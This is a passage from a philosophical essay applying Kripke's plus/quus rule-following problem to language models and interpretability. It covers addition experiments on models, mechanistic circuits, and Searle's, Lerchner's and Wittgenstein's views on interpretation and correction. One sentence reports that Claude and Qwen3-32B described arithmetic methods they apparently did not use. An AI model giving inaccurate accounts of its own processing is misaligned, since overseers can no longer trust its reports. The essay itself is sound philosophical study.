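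These were open models with at most 70 billion parameters. The researchers switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode and gave the models no tools, so the figures don't show how well the strongest systems add. Barman and colleagues also point out that longer numbers test both the ability to represent a long numeral and the ability to apply the procedure to it, and that their experiments don't fully separate the two.

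### What a fall in accuracy has to do with quus

The results show that these models had limited competence. Llama-3.2-1B could do 15-digit sums, but it would have been a mistake to trust it with 17-digit ones on that basis. Barman and colleagues go further and say that the problem of plus and quus predicts this collapse. They conclude from Kripke's argument that we shouldn't expect models to learn to follow a rule from finite use.

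Kripke's sceptic accepts that a person asked for 68 + 57 will answer 125, and asks what makes that answer correct. His argument doesn't predict that someone who learns from a finite number of examples will fail on new cases. That prediction would be wrong about people, who also learn addition from a finite number of examples. Most of them can add longer numbers than their teachers ever set.

Llama's failures, then, don't vindicate the sceptic. Even if it had added 19-digit numbers perfectly, he could have suggested that it was computing a function that departs from addition at 25 digits. The failures also don't show that Llama computes quus. Quus has a definite answer for every pair of numbers, and a model that produces scattered wrong digits isn't computing any simple alternative to addition. Barman and colleagues call those digits wrong because they differ from the true sums. This assumes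 that "+" in their test means addition, which is reasonable in an experiment but is what the sceptic disputes.

The results do raise a practical question about malfunction. A model that adds 15-digit numbers but fails on 17 digits might have a general procedure that something obstructs, or a procedure that only works up to 15 digits. The Abacus result suggests an obstruction, such as losing track of which column is which, but can't show one, because it comes from a separately trained model that may use a different procedure. A more direct test would keep the original model's weights and correct only the states that record each digit's column. If the model then added 17-digit numbers correctly, it would resemble a person who knows how to add but needs paper for long sums.

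### Evidence from the mechanism

Several readers of Feser's summary thought Kripke had overlooked the obvious reply that we can look inside the machine. One argued that if we found a calculator on an alien planet, we could trace its logic gates and work out whether it adds or quadds.

This reply is right about quus. A circuit for quus needs some part that separates numbers below 57 from the rest and makes the answer 5 for the second group. Without such a part, the circuit doesn't compute quus, regardless of which sums have been tried. We can therefore learn about untested cases from the mechanism, which we can't do from a list of past answers. For a language model the evidence is weaker, because the exception might lie in a component that has been inactive on every input so far, like the idle unit in the three-unit network. Researchers can rule this out in a very small network by examining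 every weight, but they can't yet do so in a model with billions of weights.

Another reader gave the example of a computer with high and low voltages, where someone has to decide which is 0 and which is 1. A gate whose output is high whenever at least one of its two inputs is high computes "or" if high means 1. If high means 0, its output is 0 whenever at least one input is 0, so it computes "and". Knowing all the wiring doesn't settle which one it computes, just as knowing the circles doesn't settle whether the modular network adds or multiplies.

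Knowing a network's mechanism rules out rival rules that would need different machinery. It doesn't settle what the symbols mean or what counts as an error, because a circuit diagram describes only how the parts behave. If a calculator has a broken gate, an accurate diagram of its circuit shows what the gate does but not that it is broken.

### What the network would do in better conditions

Defenders of dispositions usually reply to the finite cases by idealising. They say a person would give the sum of any two numbers if they had enough time, memory and attention. Kripke answers that we have no idea what would happen if someone's brain were stuffed with extra matter. Boghossian, following Fodor, thinks Kripke asks for too much. Nobody knows everything that would be true if gases met the conditions of the ideal gas laws, but we still know that their volume would vary inversely with their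 pressure.

Boghossian doesn't think this rescues the theory, since some idealisations go too far. The fact that a tortoise would overtake a hare in conditions ideal for the tortoise doesn't mean it has the ability to overtake a hare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* contains a related objection, that a person may have no dispositions at all for numbers far beyond their reach, rather than dispositions we don't know.

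With a network, researchers can specify more precisely what an idealisation changes. Suppose we keep the weights fixed and imagine only more memory and exact arithmetic. The two-state automaton can then add numbers of any length. The circles in Llama-3.1-8B still add only modulo 100, and giving the model a new circle for the hundreds would change the mechanism itself. This way of idealising also avoids part of Buechner's circularity problem, because we can choose it before deciding which function the network computes.

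Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues that functionalists can escape the circle with a minor and natural addition to the standard account of what it is for a physical system to compute a function. Any such addition has to say which conditions are normal without mentioning the function. This looks possible for a chip, since engineers could specify a range of temperatures and voltages, and we could ask what the chip would output if it stayed within them. But the sceptic can still ask why those conditions are the normal ones. A trained network might rely on rounding errors to get some answers right, and exact arithmetic would then remove part of its method.

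*Semantic Dispositionalism without Exceptions* defends dispositions in a different way, by demanding less of them. It replaces the requirement that someone who means addition must be disposed to give the sum of any pair of numbers with a weaker one. For column addition, a weaker requirement might be to get each single column right. There are only 200 cases, so a researcher could test them all. But those tests wouldn't show whether a system repeats the step correctly across a long sum, since it might do every single column correctly and still stop carrying after the fifty-seventh.

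These replies greatly reduce the problem of finite cases but do little about error. Wright agrees with Kripke on this point. He thinks understanding an expression is less like a disposition than like an ability to suit one's use of it to certain constraints, and such an ability can fail. Wright (1984) notes in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language* that factors, even common ones, can interfere with a disposition too, so we can say that someone was disposed to answer 85 but answered 75 because they were tired. We would still have to explain why tiredness interferes with adding instead of being one of the conditions in which the person's rule gives 75.

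### Natural functions and simple ones

David Lewis's followers think that something outside a person helps settle which function the person means by "+". On their view, some properties and functions are more natural than others, regardless of what anybody thinks. Our use of "+" is finite and imperfect, but it might be enough to pick out addition, because addition is a natural function and quus isn't. Burgess compares this to cutting a crystal, which splits along one of its own planes even though the jeweller taps only a small part of its surface. He admits that he can only respond to this view with an incredulous stare.

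Applied to networks, this proposal would settle which answers are correct as well as which rule covers untested cases. The modular network with three wrong answers would be adding, and the three would be mistakes, because addition is more natural than a function with those exceptions. But the proposal seems too generous. Addition is also the natural function closest to a table of memorised sums, so naturalness alone would give the same result for a memorising network as for one with a general method. It is also hard to say how much error the proposal allows. GPT-2 got about 30% of sums right within its training range, and the other 70% might be mistakes in adding or a sign that it wasn't adding. Naturalness also can't be used to choose between addition modulo 113 and multiplication among the powers of 4 modulo 227, because the two have the same structure.

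Another reply, which may seem easier, is that addition is the simplest function that fits the answers. Kripke objects that simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses about some fact, but the sceptic denies that there is any such fact. Wright thinks the sceptic is entitled to deny the fact only at the end of his argument, so he can't use the denial to block a reply along the way. Wright is right about the order of the argument, but Burgess mentions another worry of Kripke's, that a human measure of simplicity would need interpreting too.

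Training tends to favour compact methods, so researchers are unlikely to find a network that computes quus. But if a network does make an unexpected exception, this tendency doesn't make the exception an error.

### Replies that work better for people

Wright's own reply to the sceptic is that people have intentions. A landowner's intention to prosecute anyone who trespasses covers endless possible trespassers, most of whom the landowner has never thought about. The landowner knows what they intend without working it out from their past behaviour or from remarks they made to themselves. If we accept this ordinary idea of intention, a person asked what they meant by "+" can simply remember that they meant addition. Wright claims only that the sceptic has given no argument against this idea, not that it is free of problems.

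This is a good answer for people, but it is hard to use for a network, because crediting the modular network with an intention to add would assume the content we want to explain. A language model can write that it means addition by "+", but Claude and Qwen3-32B have both described methods they apparently didn't use.

Boghossian reaches a similar position by arguing that nobody can consistently deny that there are facts about meaning. Whether a sentence is true depends on what it means, so without facts about meaning there would be none about truth. But to say that a class of sentences states no facts, we have to treat truth as a real property that those sentences can't have. The sceptic's conclusion therefore requires truth to be a real property and also implies that it isn't. Boghossian rejects the sceptic's argument and concludes that facts about meaning are real but can't be reduced to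 facts of another kind.

That argument doesn't rule out scepticism about networks. Someone could consistently accept that there are facts about what people mean but deny that there are facts about what a network computes, because their own words would still have meanings. And if Boghossian is right that meaning can't be reduced to other facts, researchers can't expect to derive it from even a complete list of weights and activations.

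### Is this only underdetermination?

Evidence always fits more than one theory. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this with "grue", which applies to green things until some future date and to blue things afterwards. Every emerald anyone has seen so far is both green and grue, yet we expect emeralds to stay green. Wright points out that the sceptic's argument from finite past use is the same puzzle, so it can show that there is no fact about meaning only if Goodman's puzzle has no solution.

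Wright sees a limit to the comparison with Goodman's puzzle, which is about inference from evidence. People don't normally infer what they mean by "plus" from their past sums. But researchers do have to infer what a network computes from its outputs and internal states, so the comparison fits networks better than people. When researchers ask whether a model will handle 40-digit sums the same way it handles 20-digit ones, they face ordinary uncertainty about untested cases. They can reduce it by running more tests, tracing the circuit and checking whether their account predicts failures nobody has yet seen.

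Buechner's second paper distinguishes weak scepticism, which challenges a claim to knowledge but allows that some evidence could support it, from strong scepticism, which allows no such evidence. He maintains that Kripke's argument about computers is more than the weak kind. He seems to be wrong about the finite cases, or at least about the modular network, where 12,769 runs provide all the evidence needed.

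He has a better case about error. Two researchers could agree on every weight, activation and output of the network with three wrong answers, and still disagree about whether it had made three mistakes. Their predictions would be the same, so this differs from a choice between theories that fit the same evidence. The problem isn't limited to meaning. Burgess says that a follower of Darwin can describe what a heart does, but not what it is *for*. If he is right, a doctor and a sceptic could disagree in the same way about whether an irregular heartbeat is a malfunction. Those who accept teleosemantics would say the heart's evolutionary history settles the matter. For the network, the nearest equivalent is that its makers trained it on correct sums and would have changed it if they had noticed the three answers.

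## Does computation need an interpreter?

The facts about a network may not settle whether it has made a mistake. John Searle argues in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that physics doesn't even settle whether something is computing. Computing means manipulating symbols by rules that depend only on their form, or syntax, and in his view nothing is a symbol until someone treats it as one. If he is right, a network runs an algorithm only from the point of view of people who describe it that way.

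### Syntax and physics

Searle starts from Alan Turing's definition of a computer as a machine that rewrites 0s and 1s. A laptop contains only physical states, such as high and low voltages, that we could treat as 0s and 1s. Water pipes would do as well, and other writers had suggested trained pigeons, or cats that open gates by straining at their leashes. We can make a carburettor from brass or steel but not from pigeons, because it has to produce a particular physical effect, whereas a computer only needs states to which we can assign symbols.

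One consequence is that everything is a computer under some description. Searle claims that the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matches the program's structure. This is close to Putnam's argument about rocks, and Searle thought a stricter definition of computation, which took account of causal relations between states, would probably avoid this consequence. Preston points out that Searle considered another argument more fundamental, that we assign computational states to a physical system and never discover them in it. Similarly, we might find natural objects shaped like chairs, but nothing in nature functions as a chair until somebody uses it or regards it as one.

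He made the point more cautiously in The New York Review of Books. He wrote that nobody had yet given a clear sense to the question of whether brains are *intrinsically* digital computers, but he didn't rule out that somebody could.

In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Alexander Lerchner (2026) makes a similar claim about the step from physics to symbols. A transistor may settle at 5 volts by itself, which he calls discretization. But for 5 volts to count as the symbol "1", someone has to assign it that symbol from a fixed set, which he calls alphabetization. He argues that only a "mapmaker", an agent with experiences and concepts of its own, can make this assignment. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a physical change, but it makes no difference to the computation if the mapmaker counts both voltages as the same symbol. The same sequence of voltages could stand for Beethoven's Fifth Symphony or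 a stream of share prices, depending on how the mapmaker interprets it.

Lerchner uses this premise in an argument about consciousness, but it would matter for interpretability even if that argument failed. He holds that anyone who picks out part of a network's activity as a "hidden state" has already turned a physical process into symbols.

### One gate, two functions

Logic gates are the small circuits used to build digital computers. As we saw earlier, the same gate can compute "or" or "and" depending on which voltage counts as 1. *Computational Individuation* uses the philosopher Mark Sprevak's example of a gate with two inputs, which treats voltages up to 5 volts as low and anything above that as high. Its output is high only when both inputs are high.

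| Voltages | If high is 1 and low is 0 | If high is 0 and low is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| low, low → low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high → low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low → low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high → high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

In the middle column, the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. In the last column, the output is 1 if at least one input is 1, so it computes OR. This happens because "not both" means the same as "at least one is not":

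NOT (x AND y) = (NOT x) OR (NOT y)

The labels change which function we say the gate computes, but not how its output voltage depends on its input voltages. Relabelling also can't make the gate compute any function we like, because even if we label each of its three wires separately, one row of the table will always have a different output from the other three. That allows eight functions, including AND and OR, but not "exclusive or", which gives 1 in exactly two of the four rows.

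The choice between AND and OR also matters less once the wires are connected to something outside the circuit. Suppose there are two keys, turning each one makes one input high, and a high output unlocks a safe. We can use AND and say that the safe opens if both keys are turned, or use OR and say that it stays locked if the first key or the second is not turned. Both describe the same behavior.

Many philosophers who identify computations by structure alone accept that the gate's structure doesn't determine which of the two functions it computes. *Computational Individuation* argues that accepting this commits them to an absurd conclusion. If 0 and 1 can trade places without changing the structure, they have the same structural role, so someone who can appeal only to structure has to conclude that there is just one digit.

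This argument seems to confuse the labels with the states they name. In our gate, one low input makes the output low, but the output is high only when both inputs are high. So low and high have different roles, whichever we call 1. If we swapped the voltages themselves, we would have a different gate. Even in a perfectly symmetrical circuit, an inverter would need two distinct states to turn each into the other.

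### Which voltages count as the same?

Lerchner's mapmaker also has to decide which physical states to group together. Suppose a gate has three voltages, and its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. We always count low as 0 and high as 1. If we count medium as 0, the gate computes AND, because the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If we count medium as 1, it computes OR. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir (2022) uses cases where a system implements several computations at once to argue for a semantic view, on which what the states represent helps determine what the system computes.

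*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026) describes a different answer, Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account. On this account, the names "0" and "1" are arbitrary, but how the mechanism processes voltages determines which ones belong to the same digit. If the output wire leads to a switch that closes only at a high voltage, medium has the same effect as low. If the switch also closes at medium, medium has the same effect as high. An engineer could test the switch to find out which. If the wire leads to both kinds of switch, the gate supplies AND to one and OR to the other, and both are facts about the circuit.

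Lerchner replies that a mechanism can have stable states, but that a mapmaker must still group them into a finite alphabet. However, a lock groups keys without anyone's help. It opens for any key whose shape is close enough to the right one, just as a switch may respond the same way to 2.0 and 2.1 volts. Lerchner could say that the lock only discretizes and doesn't turn keys into symbols. That's true, but then grouping physical states doesn't require a mapmaker, and he needs a separate argument that symbols do.

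The mechanistic account also has to allow different machines to perform the same computation. *Computational Individuation* discusses an example from Dimitri Coelho Mollo, in which one device's low range runs from 0 to 4 volts and another's from 0 to 5. Most people would want to say that the two devices perform the same computation. They do if we identify states by what they do in the device, but not if we identify them by their voltage.

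Chalmers's causal account also makes an observer unnecessary. It requires a system's parts to affect one another as the algorithm's components would. Our two-voltage gate has the causal structure of both AND and OR, so on this account it implements both, even if an observer cares about only one.

### Labels, variables and levels of detail

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, object that mechanistic accounts still need an observer. They argue that the physical facts alone don't determine what counts as a state, where the system ends or how to map it onto a computation, so someone has to decide.

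Ma and Kanai answer this objection by separating three kinds of choice. They accept that names for states depend entirely on the observer. Scientists also choose a system's boundary, its variables and the interventions to consider, partly on the basis of theory. But once scientists have made those choices, how finely to divide the system's states depends on how the system responds to interventions.

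One measure that they mention, effective information, shows how this could work. Suppose a circuit has four states. From A, B or C it moves at random to one of those three, and from D it stays in D. If we set the circuit to each state equally often, our choice tells us the following amount about what it does next:

2 − ¾ log₂ 3 ≈ 0.81 bits

Now we treat A, B and C as a single state. The circuit either stays in that state or stays in D, so if we set each equally often, knowing which one we set gives us exactly 1 bit of information about the next state. On this measure, two states describe the circuit better than four, whatever we call them.

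The comparison depends partly on our choice of how often to set each state. If we set the four-state circuit to D half the time and divide the other half equally among A, B and C, the measure gives 1 bit for that circuit too. But the simpler description still loses nothing about which states lead to which, since A, B and C all have the same effects. This is a fact about the circuit, and it would be false of a circuit in which A led to D.

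Ma and Kanai argue that a choice of variables, unlike a name, can turn out to be wrong. If we treat A, B and C as one state, we predict that it won't matter which of them we start from, whereas calling a high voltage "0" makes no prediction. Lerchner might answer that choosing which interventions to allow is already choosing an alphabet. Ma and Kanai reply that this choice isn't as arbitrary as a name, because experiments can refute it. They are right, but their reply is limited, as they acknowledge. They don't claim that a system selects its own boundary, and different measures may favour different levels of detail.

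### Does the brain literally compute?

Michael Kirchhoff raises a different problem in *The Idealized Mind* (2025). He argues that computational models of the brain are useful but that we shouldn't take them as literally true. His main example comes from David Marr's theory of vision, which says that an early stage of vision finds edges by computing a function called the Laplacian of a Gaussian:

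∇²(G * I)

Here, I is the brightness at each point of the image, G * I is a blurred version of it, and ∇² measures how quickly the slope of the brightness changes. For example, suppose a single row of pixels has brightness 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8. Leaving out the blur, we take each pixel that has two neighbours, add the neighbours and subtract twice the pixel itself. The results are 0, 6, −6, 0, and the edge is where they change from positive to negative.

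Kirchhoff's *Author's Reply to Frances Egan* lists ways in which the real function differs from anything in the brain. The function takes a continuous image without noise, blurs it over an infinite area and allows infinite precision. Neurons can't do any of this, so Kirchhoff concludes that they don't literally compute the function.

Frances Egan, in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, thinks the model describes something real. It maps physical states of the visual system, perhaps patterns of firing neurons, onto the function's inputs and outputs. The state that corresponds to an input causes the state that corresponds to the output. The model leaves out noise and much else, as scientific theories generally do, but it can still be approximately true. She adds that if noise meant that brains didn't compute, laptops wouldn't compute either.

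Kirchhoff denies that his view implies that no physical system computes. In his *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, he says that a laptop can't compute the ideal function but can approximate it as closely as we like, whereas he sees no evidence that nervous systems compute. But if an approximation is good enough for a laptop, noise and limited precision alone can't disqualify neurons. A chip with fixed, low precision also computes, so he could not distinguish laptops from eyes by saying that we can increase only a laptop's precision.

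The problem is smaller for artificial networks, because engineers specify their arithmetic exactly, including how the numbers are rounded. Kirchhoff's objection applies mainly to the simpler algorithms that researchers say a network runs. For example, cosines explained most of the variation in the output scores of the network that adds modulo 113. Egan could say that the network literally computes those cosines, though only approximately. Researchers would still need to find out whether the remaining variation is noise or comes from another mechanism.

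### What people contribute to a network's content

Three claims about interpretation are separate: that people fix what the input and output tokens mean, that researchers choose the variables in their descriptions, and that a state has content only if someone interprets it. Concluding that a network's states mean nothing until somebody interprets them confuses the third claim with the first two.

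The claim about tokens is largely true. A language model receives each piece of text as a number from a fixed list. If engineers shuffled the list and rearranged the model's first and last sets of weights to match, it would produce the same text as before. So the number for "dog" is arbitrary, and the word gets its meaning from how English speakers use it. People contribute less to the input of a network that receives photographs. They decide how a camera turns light into numbers, but the light makes one pixel brighter than another.

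Researchers choose their variables, but that doesn't make the results arbitrary. In the Othello network, linear probes worked much better when the variables were "mine" and "yours" than when they were black and white. In *Computation in Context*, Curtis-Trudel (2024) argues that claims about implementation needn't be trivial even if every physical system implemented every computation, because the context picks out a particular way of regarding the system. For interpretability, the context should at least exclude the unrestricted translations that make any network appear to implement almost any algorithm.

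Even the name a researcher gives to a hidden vector is less arbitrary than the label on a voltage, although Ma and Kanai compare reading a vector as "cat" with reading a voltage as "1". Unlike the label "1", the name "cat" implies a prediction, that pictures of cats will tend to produce the vector, so tests can show that the name is wrong.

Neither of these claims implies that a state has content only if someone interprets it. When Claude worked out how many legs a web-spinning animal has, the "spider" state helped to produce the answer 8. Anthropic's researchers found and named that state, but it had the same effect before they looked. If their interpretation gave the state its content, the content can't help to explain any answer the model gave before they found it. Egan could accept that, because she treats such content as only a gloss, but it conflicts with the view that the model answered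 8 *because* it represented a spider.

We can explain a computer's response to a key by saying which text editor it is running, but Searle thinks this explanation depends on the intentions of the people who programmed the computer. His account doesn't fit the "spider" state well, because Anthropic trained the model without planning that state.

### Can later layers do the interpreting?

Searle asks who the user is when people describe the brain as a computer. A laptop's owner reads its screen, but nobody inside a brain reads its states. In a network, the most obvious user of an internal state is the next layer. Ma and Kanai point out that different observers can give a hidden activation different meanings, but its effects on later activations are facts about the network itself.

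An interpreter would have to sort activations into kinds, connect each kind with something in the world, and judge when that connection has failed. Later layers can do the sorting. Suppose a later unit takes the activation a along the dog direction and computes ReLU(a − 2). Activations of 0.3 and 1.7 both give 0, while 3 and 5 give 1 and 3. No researcher has to set this threshold. Another unit might compute ReLU(a − 4), which gives 0 for an activation of 3 as well. The same activation can therefore count as "dog" for one part of the network and "no dog" for another, so we may need to say which part we mean.

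Later layers can't connect the state with dogs by themselves, because the connection depends on things outside them, such as the camera, the earlier layers and perhaps the training photographs. Lerchner accepts that a robot with sensors and moving parts can connect its internal symbols with things outside it, and denies only that this gives the robot any experience of what those symbols mean. Interpretability researchers who say that a state represents dogs usually need only the connection.

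Later layers also don't usually check whether a state is correct. If a fox at dusk activates the dog direction, they use the activation just as they would if the animal were a dog. If the state's meaning depended only on how later layers used it, the state could never be wrong. A network with a second source of information could detect some of these errors. For example, one component might correct the state by suppressing the dog direction when the animal's bark sounds like a fox's, though this correction could be wrong too.

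Counting every use as interpretation would also be too broad, because a doorbell would then interpret the current that reaches it. Bishop and Nasuto make a similar point using Ernst Cassirer's distinction between signals and symbols. A signal, such as 5 volts in a circuit, produces a definite response in a suitable system, while a symbol has a meaning. They argue that no arrangement of signals, however complicated, adds up to a symbol. But they say that AND and OR combine signals within the physical world, whereas Searle would say that even calling a gate AND requires an observer. So the critics of computation don't agree on where an interpreter becomes necessary.

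### Interpreters who need interpreting

If a state in a network needs an interpreter, the interpreter's states may need one too. Searle uses a version of this problem to argue against the idea that the brain computes. Suppose we explain how a computer multiplies 6 by 8 by imagining a little person inside who knows how to multiply. We can replace that person with a less capable one who only adds, and then with others who only convert numbers to binary or change single digits. Daniel Dennett thinks that if we continue, we eventually reach parts so simple that they need no little person. Searle objects that even the simplest parts handle 0s and 1s only if somebody treats their states as 0s and 1s.

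Dennett explains the mechanism well. A voltage can close a switch without being interpreted as a 1, just as the Tortoise's inference didn't need another written premise. But this doesn't explain why the result is about the number 48. The switches would work just as well if we read their voltages differently.

The same problem arises in interpretability research when one language model describes the features inside another. If no state has content until someone interprets it, the descriptions have no meaning of their own either. Researchers could give them meaning by reading them, but by the same assumption, the brain state involved when a researcher thinks about dogs would also need an interpreter.

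Ludwig Wittgenstein considers this kind of regress in *Philosophical Investigations*. Suppose a rule tells us what to do only once we have interpreted it. Any action follows the rule on some interpretation and breaks it on another, so interpretation by itself doesn't determine what the rule requires. Interpreting the interpretation doesn't help. In section 201, Wittgenstein concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that we show this grasp in what we call following the rule or going against it in actual cases.

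If that is right, either some states have content without an interpreter, or nothing has any content. Searle and Lerchner choose the first option and stop the regress with people. Searle thinks a person who consciously works through a calculation is really following rules, while a machine only behaves as if it were. For Lerchner, the mapmaker is a whole living organism whose metabolism filters its surroundings into distinct states, and there is no further interpreter inside it.

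So Lerchner accepts that, in organisms, a physical process can sort states without an outside interpreter. The gate example doesn't show that organisms are special, though he may still be right that they are. A brain's states can be relabelled as easily as a gate's. If relabelling doesn't deprive a brain's states of content, it isn't enough to deprive a network's states of content either. To distinguish brains from networks, he has to rely on his further claim that concepts require experience.

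Appealing to experience may not be enough, for the same reason that appealing to feelings didn't answer Kripke's sceptic. An experience of dogs doesn't obviously settle whether someone's concept applies to a fox at dusk.

Later layers meet one of Wittgenstein's conditions, because they respond to a state without first interpreting it. But he also thinks that following a rule has to differ from going against it. A later layer's weights determine how it responds to any state, so we can't tell from its response alone which responses would go against the rule.

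## Does following a rule require a practice of correction?

Wittgenstein looked to what people do together for the difference between following a rule and going against it. A signpost's physical form doesn't rule out reading it as an instruction to walk away from its point. In section 198 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, he writes that a person goes by a signpost only because there is a custom of using signposts. He adds in the next section that there couldn't have been only one occasion on which somebody followed a rule.

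People enter a custom through training. A teacher writes 2, 4, 6, 8, the pupil copies, and the teacher encourages or corrects until the pupil can go on alone. In one of Wittgenstein's examples, the pupil does well up to 1,000 and then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, convinced that they are continuing in the same way. Another explanation may not help, because the pupil could interpret that in an unusual way too. In the end the teacher can only say that this isn't what we call adding 2.

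If rules exist only within practices like this, researchers need to distinguish three claims. "The model follows the rule" is about a whole system, "a circuit represents the rule" is about part of one, and "the model's words mean what ours do" is about a language people already share. A practice of correction could be necessary for one of these claims to be true but not for the others.

### Being right and seeming right

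Wittgenstein's main argument concerns someone who decides to write "S" in a diary whenever a certain sensation returns. Nobody else can tell when it returns, and the diarist has no definition of "S" to consult. So whether today's sensation is the same as last week's depends only on whether it seems the same to the diarist. Wittgenstein concludes that "here we can't talk about 'right'". To count as following a rule, the diarist would have to be able to think they were following it when they weren't, and here that isn't possible. If other people could correct the diarist, an entry could seem right to the diarist and still be wrong.

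Extra checks don't help if they share a source. Wittgenstein compares them to buying several copies of the same morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. Two dog detectors in an image network would have the same problem if both had learned from the same mislabelled photographs. Their agreement about the fox at dusk wouldn't show that either was right.

But people can correct themselves when they have an independent check. If a castaway counts 31 coconuts, then counts again and gets 30, he knows that at least one count was wrong, and he can lay the coconuts out in tens to find out which. A defender of the argument would say that this works only if the castaway already means ten by "ten". Kripke allows that castaways can follow rules, but he thinks that when we say they do, we are taking them into our community and applying our own tests.

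### Kripke's communal solution

Kripke accepts the sceptic's conclusion that no fact about a person, Jones, makes it true that Jones means addition rather than quus by "+". He asks instead when we are justified in saying that Jones means addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that we may say this when Jones's answers agree with ours often enough, especially in easy cases, and his wrong answers look like mistakes in following the procedure we use. Answering 5 to 68 + 57 doesn't look like such a mistake. Saying what people mean in this way is useful because, for example, someone who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts the way they do.

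We also say that if Jones means addition, he will answer 125 when asked for 47 + 78. Wright explains that, for Kripke, this is a test of whether Jones belongs to the community of people whose use of "+" we can rely on. If Jones fails such tests too often, we stop saying he means addition.

A language model could meet Kripke's conditions for meaning addition without anybody tracing its circuits. Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the same answer to 36 + 59 as we do. Its mistakes might also count as mistakes in addition, since a poor estimate can look like a forgotten carry. The conditions could therefore justify us in saying that the model means addition while leaving open which procedure its circuits use.

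### Keeping score

Robert Brandom describes the practice in more detail in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He compares conversation to a game in which every player keeps score for all the others. Suppose the farmer sees an animal by the henhouse at dusk and says, "That's a dog." His wife records that he is committed to saying that it is an animal and that it is not a fox. She also judges whether he is entitled to the claim. If she has found red fur on the fence, she will hold him to the commitments but deny the entitlement, and he can challenge her in return. The meaning of his words depends on what they commit him to and what would entitle him to say them.

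Brandom doesn't give the community as a whole final authority over what is correct, because then the community could never be wrong. Each person keeps score from their own point of view, so anyone can challenge even a claim that everybody else accepts.

A practice of correction may still leave meanings open. Brandom tries to explain meaning by starting with performances that carry permissions and obligations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the objection that such a pattern still seems to fit more than one interpretation. For the network that adds modulo 113, a practice that permits only token 4 after tokens 1 and 3 fits both addition modulo 113 and multiplication among the powers of 4 modulo 227. Brandom could answer that number words also have uses outside sums. If people count apples with the same tokens, one apple and three more make four, and the multiplication interpretation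 seems much less plausible. Wittgenstein likewise thought that mathematical signs need a use in ordinary life. But the sceptic can reinterpret counting as well.

### Communities are finite too

A community has done far more addition than Jones, but still only a finite amount. If eight billion people each did one sum a second for a century, they would do about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ sums. There are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of numbers with up to 20 digits, so they would have covered fewer than one pair in 10²⁰. The sceptic can therefore define a new version of quus that differs from addition only on pairs nobody has added.

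Communities also make mistakes. If the right answer were whatever the community tends to give, an answer would be right even if everyone tended to reach it by forgetting the same carry. Kripke avoids this by describing only when we may *say* that Jones means addition. But Wright applies the sceptical argument to those conditions too. Yesterday, someone might have been using the sentence "Jones means addition" whenever Jones's answers agreed with ours, or under some stranger condition that has given the same verdicts so far. If the sceptic is right, nothing in the person's finite use of the sentence determines which condition they were using. The same is true of everyone else's use, so adding more people doesn't solve the problem.

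Hackett, in *Kripke and the tortoise*, requires less of agreement. There is no moment at which a pianist first plays the *Moonlight* sonata properly, yet people come to agree that she can play it when they run out of reasons to say she can't. Hackett thinks a community can use the same test to decide that a calculator adds. A reader objected that shared norms don't explain why people agree about new cases, and that a sum, unlike a sonata, has only one right answer. The reader has a point, because when two strangers give the same answer to a sum neither has seen before, how each of them works it out must be part of the explanation.

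Other philosophers stop trying to explain meaning in simpler terms. Alexander Miller, drawing on John McDowell, holds that training in a custom enables people to apply a rule directly, without further inference. He describes the custom from the start as one of following rules. This avoids Wright's objection but gives us no independent way to tell whether a new kind of speaker, such as a language model, has joined the custom.

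Verheggen, building on Donald Davidson, thinks two people could be enough for rule-following. On this view, someone can grasp the possibility of being mistaken only through exchanges with another person about a world they share. The two don't have to use words the same way. The farmer and his wife could start from different uses of "dog" and still settle many of their disagreements by going out to look at the fence.

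### Does correctness imply an "ought"?

Kripke thinks that a person who means addition *should* answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57, whatever they are disposed to answer. This "should" could naturally come from a practice, since people correct one another's use of words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* describes a "simple argument" for Kripke's view. According to this argument, meaningful words have conditions of correct use, so someone who means dog by "dog" ought to apply the word only to dogs.

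Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss, like Anandi Hattiangadi, accept that words have conditions for correct use but deny that speakers therefore ought to meet them. The word "dog" is correct for dogs and incorrect for foxes, which sorts its uses into two groups. A minimum height for a fairground ride also sorts children into two groups, but a child who is too short hasn't failed in any duty. Someone who calls a fox a dog to stop a farmer shooting it has used the word incorrectly but may have done what she should. Daniel Whiting defends the "ought" by making it defeasible, so that the fox's life could outweigh the duty to use the word correctly. His view and the simpler view that there was no such duty fit the case equally well.

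If Hattiangadi, Glüer and Wikforss are right that correctness only requires a distinction between the things a representation applies to and the things it doesn't, then a network's dog direction can apply correctly or incorrectly without being subject to any obligation. But something must still determine which things the direction applies to.

Heikinheimo (2008) describes his argument in *Rule-Following and the Irreducibility of Intentional States* as one about normativity, but it relies only on this weaker idea. He argues against definitions that identify a mental state with whatever plays a certain causal role. Like Kripke, he objects that if dispositions fixed what a word means, nobody could ever misuse it. The same argument counts against any claim that a circuit represents a rule purely because of its present causes and effects. Heikinheimo recognises that it doesn't count against teleosemantics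 in the same way, because teleosemantics makes content depend on a history of selection.

### Ginsborg's middle position

In *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, Ginsborg (2011) looks for a position between reducing meaning to dispositions and leaving it unexplained. She imagines a child who learned to count by twos from listening to other people, and who couldn't answer "What is 40 plus 2?" The child counts up to 40 and then says "42". If an adult suggests "43", the child is puzzled and insists that 42 comes next. Ginsborg thinks the child takes 42 to fit what came before without first recognising a rule that it follows. She calls this primitive normativity.

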